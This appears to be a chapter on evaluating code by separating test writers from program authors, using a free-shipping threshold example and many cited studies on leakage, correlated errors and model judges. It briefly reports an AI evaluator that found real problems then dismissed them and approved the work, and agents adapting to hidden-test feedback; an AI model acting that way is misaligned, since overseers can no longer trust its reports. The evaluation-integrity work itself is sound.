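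Before anyone runs the tests, the team records the time and a hash of the test file. A hash is a short code that a standard algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so anyone can recompute it later to confirm that the tests haven't changed. The time should come from a system that the check writer can't alter, since programmers can set the dates on their own saved changes. If the hash is public and the tests are short, the candidate's author could work out the expected values by hashing every plausible set until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. For a rubric, the file should include the judge model's name and prompt, because changing either can change the verdict.

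A hash shows only that the tests stayed the same. If the candidate already existed at the recorded time, the team also needs a record of who had access to what.

Another agent now writes the program without seeing the tests, and it uses `>` again. A script runs the tests, and two fail. If the agent gets another attempt, the team has to decide how much to tell it. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents learned the names of the hidden tests they had failed, but not their contents. Even that much feedback lets an agent adapt over many attempts, as Kaggle's entrants do, so it's worth keeping some tests back for a final run.

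The team shouldn't assume that the program is at fault whenever a test fails. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that only 35% to 51% of the tests that one Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench were valid. So disagreements go to a third reader, who could be a person or another model. This reader gets the description and the disputed order, writes down what should happen, and only then sees the two results, unlabeled and in random order. (Committing to an answer first is the same precaution as locking a judge's evidence before it scores.)

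Feng and colleagues distinguish four causes of a disagreement. If the test is wrong, only the test changes. If the program is wrong, its author rebuilds it. If the requirement is ambiguous, the contract gets a new version, and everything that depends on it has to run again. If the computing environment failed, they repair it and repeat the run.

The shop's third reader decides that shipping should be free for an order of 50, so the program is wrong, and that it should cost 5 for an order of 0, so the test is wrong.

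| Order total | Test expects | Program's result | Original tests | Amended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | fail | fail |
| 49.99 | 5 | 5 | pass | pass |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | pass | pass |
| 0 | error, amended to 5 | 5 | fail | pass |
| −1 | error | error | pass | pass |

The team logs the amendment with the old and new versions, the reason, the time, and whether the person who made the change had seen the program. It then reports both scores, 4 out of 6 on the original tests and 5 out of 6 on the amended ones. The original score can't reflect anything people learned from the program, while the amended one is probably more accurate. When the two scores are close, readers needn't worry much about the amendments. If a program scored 40% on the original tests and 95% on the amended ones, readers should check the log before believing the result.

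The team could have caught the bad test earlier. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between a task and its tests before a coding agent starts work. One agent writes an executable specification from the task description and the existing code without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into the same formal language. If the specification fails a test, a computer-checked proof shows that any program that meets the specification will fail that test too. The proof can't show whether the specification or the test is right, but a person can decide that before there is a candidate answer to favor.

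The same sequence works for rubrics. The rubric writer can also read sample answers, as long as nobody will grade those answers with the rubric.

Of these steps, only hiding the program from the test writer has strong experimental support. The evidence for hiding tests from the program's author is much weaker. The case for frozen interfaces, hashes, a third reader and double reporting rests on reasoning and on similar practices in other fields.

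### Who may read what

| Role | May read | Must not read |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the description | The shop's requests, the existing code | Any candidate |
| Check writer and check reviewer | Frozen description and interface, surrounding code | The candidate, its output, its author's notes |
| Candidate's author | Frozen description and interface, surrounding code, names of failed checks | The text of the checks, their expected values |
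| Script that runs the checks | Candidate and checks | – |
| Third reader | Description, disputed input, then both results without labels | Which side produced which result, until the ruling is on record |
| Reader of the final report | Everything, including the log | – |

Feng and colleagues have a similar table for their project. Their test writer and reference-program writer work from the same contract, and neither can see the other's files or results. By default, the two also use models from different families, which should reduce shared errors as well as exposure.

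Telling an agent not to open a file is weak protection if it can search the whole project. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the body of each relevant function with a placeholder that fails with the error "implementation hidden", keeping the function's name and inputs. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that could connect only to the model provider. The researchers then searched the agents' logs for access to files derived from the developers' tests, and reran the affected cases in a stricter sandbox.

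They also tested how much of the project to hide. Eight combinations of agent and model wrote tests for 2,051 requirements, once with only the relevant code hidden and once with all of the project's working code hidden. Hiding everything lowered the share of tests that passed on the real program by up to 10 percentage points. It had less effect on the share that also caught every planted fault the developers' own test caught, which fell by 4 points at most. For the combination with the most passing tests, the first share fell from 82.8% to 75.4%, while the second hardly moved, from 33.8% to 33.7%. The surrounding code apparently helps agents write tests that run, so there is little reason to hide it. (No agent saw the relevant code, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of exposure.)

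Even the best of these separated tests matched the developers' tests at detecting faults on only about a third of the requirements. Qi and colleagues attribute this mostly to unclear requirements. Of the tests that passed but missed faults, 90% to 99% fell short where the requirement didn't clearly specify the setup or expected outcome.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) points to a different weakness, which is that agents are poor at deciding what to test. Six agents wrote whole test suites from a specification, and the best agent's suites caught 55% of planted faults. Letting the agents also run a correct version of the program didn't improve their scores, so an imprecise specification can't have been the main problem. Both explanations could be right, because Qi and colleagues used short scenarios from real projects, which leave more unsaid than a full specification does.

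### When only the code exists

Many programs have no written task description. The check writer then has nothing but the code, which is exactly what they shouldn't copy.

Zhao and colleagues tried a fix for this case in their experiment with real Java bugs. A model reads the faulty method and writes a specification of what the method is meant to do, without quoting the code. The model then writes tests from a new prompt that contains the specification instead of the method. This requires only one more call to the model.

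They compared four conditions, which differed in whether the test writer saw the specification, the method, both or neither. The surrounding code was visible in all four. The rows for code only and neither repeat the earlier results for comparison, and the last two columns are averages out of 318 methods:

| Test writer saw | Fault-revealing tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Methods with a detected bug | Methods with a fault-enforcing test |
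|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 4.50% | 2.69% | 73 | 48 |
| Code only | 2.98% | 3.84% | 45 | 62 |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% | 55 | 29 |
| Both | 3.17% | 3.80% | 52 | 61 |

Replacing the code with a specification raised the number of methods with a detected bug from 45 to 73. When the code stayed beside the specification, the number rose only to 52, so about three-quarters of the gain disappeared. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that task descriptions hardly helped when the model could also see the program. Adding a good description to the prompt isn't enough without also removing the code.

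A test writer who can't see the code needs something else to work from. Models given neither the code nor a specification wrote the fewest fault-enforcing tests, but they also missed many bugs that the specification helped them find. Only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the program, compared with 81% of the tests written from specifications.

A specification written from faulty code can repeat the fault. To see how often this happens, two people read all 636 specifications that two of the models wrote with a stronger prompt, which told the models to look for mistakes in the code first.

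| Specification | Gemini 2.5 Pro: methods | Bug detected | Fault-enforcing test | Qwen3-Coder-Plus: methods | Bug detected | Fault-enforcing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the bug | 48 | 6 | 24 | 66 | 14 | 23 |
| Described the right behavior | 198 | 80 | 13 | 151 | 55 | 11 |
| Did neither | 72 | 14 | 6 | 101 | 17 | 6 |

The bug carried over into 15% of Gemini's specifications and 21% of Qwen's. When it did, 50% of Gemini's methods and 35% of Qwen's got a fault-enforcing test, compared with about 7% otherwise. But even when the specification described the right behavior, the tests detected the bug only about 40% of the time.

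Across all the models, the stronger prompt raised the number of methods with a detected bug from 73 to 87. It also raised the share of tests that failed on both versions from 16% to 18%, presumably because models sometimes invented mistakes to correct. When models got the same advice but could still see the code while writing tests, they detected bugs in only 54 methods.

One of the faulty methods put a tooltip's text into a web page without escaping it (converting characters, such as quotation marks, that could break the page). The simpler prompt produced a specification saying that the text should be properly escaped, which sounds like the caller's job. Three of the tests written from it were fault-enforcing, and none revealed the fault. With the stronger prompt, the specification said that the method itself escapes the text, and five tests revealed the fault.

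A model can repair that specification because it knows how web pages work, but it doesn't know the shop's policy. Nothing in `total > 50` suggests that an order of exactly 50 should ship free, so the specification would most likely say "orders over 50 ship free" and the tests would enforce the mistake. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, therefore count a specification generated from buggy code as derived from the code, even if the test writer sees nothing else. The method reduces the code's influence but doesn't remove it. It would make sense to show the specification to someone who knows the shop's policy before anybody writes tests, because they are more likely to notice a wrong sentence than a wrong `>`.

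The bugs come from well-known public projects, so the models may also have done better by remembering how a method was supposed to work. Zhao and colleagues argue that paraphrasing the code as a specification reduces this risk, but the model that writes the specification still sees the original code and could recognize it. The gains might be smaller on a company's private code.

The method does little harm when the code is already correct. The share of tests that wrongly failed rose from 37% to 39%, and the tests covered slightly more of the code. The method also made repeated revision safer. Over three rounds, models working from a specification gained an average of 36 fault-revealing tests and 18 fault-enforcing ones. When they worked from the code, those numbers were roughly reversed.

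People can also write the missing requirements themselves, as Ma did for ten bugs. The best of the five models produced expected results that agreed with the requirements on 89% of test cases and with the program on 86%. Three others had gaps of 2 to 3 points in the same direction, and one had almost none. The gaps couldn't have been much larger, because the researchers' own reading of the requirements agreed with the program on 96% of cases. Performance varied a lot by bug. All five models were perfect on one involving time zones but struggled with one that required counting a number's digits. All ten bugs came from a single library, so results elsewhere could be quite different.

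### Systems that already separate the roles

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an agent that writes the program, an agent that designs tests without seeing the program, and a script that runs the tests and reports errors back. The paper compares this setup with a single agent that writes the program and then the tests in one conversation, using the now very old GPT-3.5.

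| Measure | HumanEval: one agent | HumanEval: separate agents | MBPP: one agent | MBPP: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with correct expected results | 61.0% | 87.8% | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| Lines covered by the tests | 72.5% | 87.5% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Tasks solved | 71.3% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 89.9% |

The gains of 27 and 38 points in test accuracy may have causes other than hiding the answer. The separate test designer also had its own prompt, which asked for basic, edge and large-scale cases. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a single agent may do worse because it must divide its attention between two jobs.

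AgentCoder has no third reader and treats every failed test as a fault in the program. About one test in ten was wrong, so some of its error reports would have led the programmer to break correct code.

In 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. Before coding each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree on the criteria, which numbered 27 for one stage.

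The generator drafts these criteria before the code exists, so it can't copy them from the code. But it can still misread the request and write that misreading into the agreement, and the evaluator will catch this only by checking the criteria against the specification.

Anthropic's evidence comes from a few individual runs. In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each built a tool for making retro video games. Games made with the single agent's tool didn't respond to the player's controls, while those made with the full system's tool could be played. The full system also cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison can't show how much using a separate evaluator contributed, because the full system also had a planner, more computation and agreed criteria.

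Separating the evaluator wasn't enough to make it strict. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its prompt several times before its judgments were reasonable. When a stronger model became available, Anthropic dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the work at the end instead. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth using only on tasks the model can't do reliably alone.

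Feng and colleagues have the most complete separation, with a test writer who never sees the reference program. The tests for each requirement had to fail on the version of that program from before the requirement was added, as in the red step of test-driven development, and pass on every later version. Human reviewers and trial runs then cut 123 candidate tasks to 61. The evidence concerns the quality of the finished tasks, and there was no comparison group whose test writers could read the reference program, so the project shows that the arrangement is workable but not how much it helps.

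### Two ways to measure leakage

A team can test whether its separation works by planting a small fault in each of several programs it trusts, such as replacing `>=` with `>`. Some check writers see the faulty program, while others see only the description. The team then runs every check on the faulty and original versions and counts the fault-revealing and fault-enforcing checks from each group. Reading the checks isn't enough, because a check fitted to the answer often looks reasonable.

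A team would need about 200 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that Konstantinou and colleagues found (25% against 14%). It could use fewer if it had both kinds of check written for every fault.

Planted faults can also expose a leak that hiding the code doesn't prevent. Suppose a test checks that the total on an invoice equals the price of the items plus `shipping_fee(items)`. Its author may never have seen the program's code, but the test calls the program's own function to get the fee. If the fee is wrong, both sides of the comparison are wrong by the same amount and the test passes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) studied tests like this in an air traffic control simulator, using 366 planted faults. Changing one check to take its expected value from the specification instead of the simulator's own state caught 8 more faults without adding any assertions.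 Making the opposite change to a sound check caught 4 fewer.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used planted faults to test what coding agents do when a program may conflict with its specification. Four agents wrote checks for 291 requirements after being shown a program. They were told to treat the specification as the standard, but not whether the program met it. A set of checks counted as faithful if it rejected a program that broke the requirement and accepted every program that met it. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. Each agent's rate was 19 to 31 percentage points lower when the program it saw broke the requirement than when the program was correct. The drop could be smaller relative to seeing no program.

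The other measurement involves swapping checks between candidates, as with the shuffled test suites in the discussion of mutual information. Suppose four agents each write a version of the shipping program, two using `>` and two using `>=`, and each version gets its own test for an order of 50.

| How the tests were written | Pass rate on own test | Pass rate on the other programs' tests |
|---|---|---|
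| After reading the program | 100% | 33% |
| From the description | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, each program passes its own test and the test written for the one other program that makes the same choice. The gap of 67 points is a sign of leakage. In the bottom row, the two correct programs pass every test and the two faulty ones fail every test, so it makes no difference which program a test was written for. This method works without knowing which programs are right, but it misses mistakes that all the programs and tests share.

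If some of the other candidates are known to be correct, the same method shows how often checks reject good work. Correct programs that behave differently are hard to find, so Zhong and colleagues split a specification into separate requirements and made programs that each break only one. A program that breaks the rule about negative totals still gets the fee for an order of 50 right, so a check on that fee should accept it. In a sample of 50 tasks, human reviewers confirmed 98% of the resulting classifications. The agents' checks sometimes rejected correct programs, so their faithfulness was 11 to 22 points lower than the rate at which they caught faulty programs.

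*Probe to Generate* (2026) makes its alternatives automatically by rewriting the reference program without changing its behavior, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten version. This removes tests that depend on the program's internal names or structure. It can't catch a test that requires the exact words "Total must be positive", because the rewritten programs produce the same message. To catch that test, the team needs a program by someone who worded the message differently.

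## Where separation leaks and when a check writer must look

A tester's expected values are in effect a second version of the program, worked out by hand for a few inputs. Even if the tester never sees the program, both versions can contain the same error, for example if the tester and the programmer both misread "50 or more".

### Agreement without contact

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. The method depends on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.01%.

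But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are tricky, each version fails on a random half of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each version still fails on 1% of all inputs, but both fail on 2% × ¼ = 0.5%, which is 50 times as often. In general, if θ is the probability that a version fails on a given input,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ,

with the mean and variance taken over all inputs. Authors who never communicate will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever difficulty varies. They will often agree on the wrong answer too. For an order of exactly 50, the only wrong fee anybody is likely to write is 5.

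Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used 27 versions, which people at two universities had written independently from the same specification. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had misdescribed it. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

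Coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 implementations of one specification and counted 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the implementations had failed independently. Some pairs often failed together even though they came from different agents or used different programming languages.

### What a different model adds

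Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. (Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.)

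Choosing a model from another company helped only modestly. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by only 2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by 7 points and the same accuracy difference raised it by 5. Two Helm models sold by different companies gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

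Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right on 90% of four-option questions, it is about 81%, so if they agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Judges also gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so self-preference extends to other developers' models. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a more capable Llama model's.

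Two studies help separate the benefit of a different model from that of a fresh context. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models repeatedly made rough numerical estimates. A second estimate from the same model provides a fresh context without changing the model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges choosing the better of two answers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They converted the average error correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The last column below applies this formula to two opinions.

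| Two opinions from | Source | Error correlation | Worth this many independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same small model | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Different small models | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Leading models, same company | Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 1.43 |
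| Leading models, different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.87 |

The tasks differ, so only rows from the same study are comparable. The first two rows suggest changing the model adds something a fresh context can't, but much less than a full second opinion. Among leading models, using one from a different company made no difference.

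Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could produce the pattern in the last row, even though it looks like an argument for pairing a strong model with a weak one. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so accurate judges tend to be marked wrong on the same pairs. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong, two strong judges each misjudge 5% of pairs and a weak judge misjudges 34%, all independently. The measured correlation between errors would be 0.33 for the two strong judges and 0.07 for a strong judge and the weak one. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed their results, but they report this for the weaker judges, which make far more mistakes of their own. Label errors could also explain part of the trend toward more similar mistakes in more accurate models.

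Adding five weak judges to six leading ones raised their majority-vote accuracy on the main benchmark only from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three leading models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

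A second model may help more with open-ended work. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined English translations of Pali texts by four models and found 150 passages where at least one model made a major error. In 132 of those passages, only one model did. But the study judged only translations that differed greatly from the reference translations, so it could have missed errors in the others.

In earlier tests of 37 models, verifiers also helped most with answers from other model families. Using a different model as well as a fresh context is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody treats the models' agreement as two independent confirmations. If the description itself is misleading, someone who knows the shop's policy will help more than a third model.

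### Leaks through edits and explanations

A check writer who never opens the program can still learn about it from the task description, if somebody edits the description after the program exists. Suppose the shop's manager sees the program charge 5 for an order of exactly 50, decides this is close enough, and changes the description to "orders over 50 ship free". A check writer who reads only the description will now expect a charge of 5. Specifications that a model writes from faulty code can pass the code's mistakes into the checks in the same way.

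The manager is entitled to change the policy. To find out whether the edit reflects such a change, the team can ask someone who hasn't seen the program to approve it, and keep the checks written from the old description for comparison.

Repeated rounds of feedback are harder to avoid. When a test fails, somebody tells its author "expected 0, got 5" and asks for another look. The author now knows the program's output on the input that matters most. By the earlier bound, six such messages, each carrying one bit of information, allow a difference of about 20 percentage points in the pass rate of a 50-test suite.

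Some feedback is necessary because many generated tests don't run at first. Konstantinou and colleagues let models repair only compilation errors, which reveal little about what a program does. Reporting crashes is riskier because the program may be at fault, and a model that has to remove the error may write a test that avoids the crash. When the dispute is about an expected value, the team should send it to a third reader rather than to the check's author.

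### When the description allows two readings

Separation causes problems when the task is vague. Suppose the description offers free shipping at a total of 50 but doesn't say whether the total is before or after discounts. A customer buys goods worth 55 with a 10% coupon and pays 49.50. The program uses 55 as the total and ships the order free. A tester who hasn't seen the program uses 49.50 and expects a fee of 5, so the test rejects a program that follows a legitimate reading. A tester who had seen the program would probably have noticed the ambiguity.

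Such rejections mostly make a failure weaker evidence that a program is wrong. In the earlier example, 70% of programs were right, and the checks passed 95% of the right programs and 30% of the wrong ones, so a program that failed had a 14% chance of being right. If a fifth of the right programs that used to pass now fail because they chose the other reading, that chance rises to 44%. The chance that a passing program is right falls only slightly, from 88% to 86%.

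Letting the tester read the program would remove these false failures, but it would also hide the ambiguity, because the tester would probably adopt the program's reading. Konstantinou and colleagues warn that vague descriptions can result in code and tests based on the same wrong interpretation. A false failure at least reveals the ambiguity, as long as a person looks at it before an agent "fixes" the program. The shop can then decide the rule. Until it does, the test should accept either fee.

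### Inputs from the code, expected values from the task

The best reason to look at a program is to see where it may have faults. For instance, a special case for gift cards would suggest a test that nobody would think of from the description. The tester still doesn't have to take that test's expected fee from the program.

Choosing inputs and working out expected values seem to need different information. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the task description alone often triggered the fewest faults but still detected the most. The obvious arrangement is for one writer to read the program and choose inputs, and for another, who has only the description, to work out the expected values.

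A September 2026 study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tried the second half of this. From programs that five models had written for tasks in four Python benchmarks, the researchers kept 6,066 with hard-to-trigger faults. They then selected test suites from a pool of generated tests. On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the selection method, but detected only 1% to 2%.

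The researchers kept the inputs from tests that triggered a fault and threw away the expected values. A model then wrote new expected values from the task description, with the program hidden. For suites selected by mutation score, detection rose in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of about 6.6 percentage points. The largest rise, from 1.0% to 28.6% for GPT-5 mini on BigCodeBench, is the source of the study's ceiling of about 30%.

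That suite had triggered 77% of the faults. So even when the model had a suitable input and could not see the faulty program, it caught only about 37% of the faults it could have caught. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a description when writing a program will misread it again when working out an expected value.

The result needs some caution because detection didn't improve for suites selected by line or branch coverage. The researchers explain that only the expected values had changed, but detection depends on expected values, so this doesn't explain much. They also found the useful inputs by comparing each faulty program with a correct one, which a real tester doesn't have. The experiment supports dividing the work but also shows that somebody still has to check the expected values.

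### Tests aimed at one change or one program

Meta has built a system around looking at the candidate. Unlike the hardening tests discussed earlier, what Harman and colleagues call catching tests are meant to fail on a faulty change before it goes live. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* describes how the company generates catching tests for changes that look risky:

1. A model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the programmer intended.
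2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong.
3. It plants each of those mistakes in the old version of the code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the planted mistakes.
5. The system runs those tests on the real change and keeps any that fail.

The check writer uses the change to choose what to test, but takes the expected values from the old version. If a programmer tidying the shipping code accidentally turns `>=` into `>`, a test for an order of 50 will pass on the old code and fail on the new. If the old code already contained `>`, the test's expected fee would be wrong.

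Tests from this process failed on 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for tests from Meta's ACH tool, which is given only the old code. Many of the failures were false alarms, because changes are often supposed to alter what a program does. Automatic filters cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. Meta then contacted engineers about 41 failures, describing the changed behavior and asking whether it was expected, without asking them to read a test. The engineers confirmed eight faults, four of them serious. Their answers, which took a few minutes when the behavior was expected, in effect supplied the missing task description.

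Meta doesn't add these tests to its codebase. This limits the harm from a test fitted too closely to one change, because the test can't reject someone else's correct code later.

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TrickCatcher, a system for finding faults in programs that pass their existing tests. A model reads the program and its specification and writes several variants of the program. Separately, it writes a test input generator from the specification alone. The system then runs the generated inputs on the program and its variants and looks for differences in their outputs.

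This reverses the division of labor suggested above, because the inputs come from the task while the variants, which supply the competing answers, come partly from the candidate. Variants of a faulty program tend to keep its fault, so an earlier version of the method (*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, 2024) looked for inputs on which the variants differed instead of trusting the majority. On 366 human-written and 151 AI-written programs, TrickCatcher's precision was 2.65 times that of the best earlier methods, and its recall was 1.8 times theirs. These gains are impressive, but they started from a low baseline. In the earlier paper's experiments, only 6.3% of the tests that a model wrote when simply asked for them were right.

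### Why a failure can prove more than a pass

When an expected value comes from the task, it doesn't matter how the tester found the input. Suppose somebody studies the shipping program, hoping to embarrass its author, and reports that it charges 5 for an order of 50. Anyone can read "50 or more" in the task, run the program and confirm the fault. The tester's motives and knowledge of the program may explain why they tried 50, but they don't affect whether 5 is wrong.

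A correct program that always gives the same output for the same input won't fail by luck, however many inputs a hostile tester tries. This differs from searching noisy data, where an analyst who examines 2,000 genes will find an impressive correlation by chance. But a correct program can still fail a test whose expected value is wrong. If 2% of expected values are wrong, a suite of 40 tests has a 55% chance of containing at least one bad test. Somebody should therefore check every failure against the description, which is much less work than rechecking the whole suite.

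A check's reliability depends heavily on where its expected value comes from. At Meta, only about a fifth of the failures reported to engineers were confirmed faults, even after filtering, because the expected values came from the old program and the new one should not always behave the same way.

A pass from the same tester is much weaker evidence. Someone who has read the program can deliberately choose orders of 20 and 80 because it handles them correctly, take both fees from the description, and report two passes. The expected values are right, but the tester already knew the program would pass. Even a tester with no such intention may skip an input because the code for it looks fine. Someone who sees only the passes can't tell whether the tester chose easy inputs or searched hard for a failure and found none.

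A determined search that finds no faults is good evidence that a program is right, if the team knows how good the searcher is. The team can measure this by giving the searcher programs with planted faults. If the searcher finds 80% of those faults and raises no false alarms, then failing to break a program raises its probability of being right from 0.70 to 0.92. Without such a trial, the safest order is to run the blind checks first and report their score, then let someone read the program and try to break it. Any fault that person confirms counts against the program, but passing their checks doesn't change the score.
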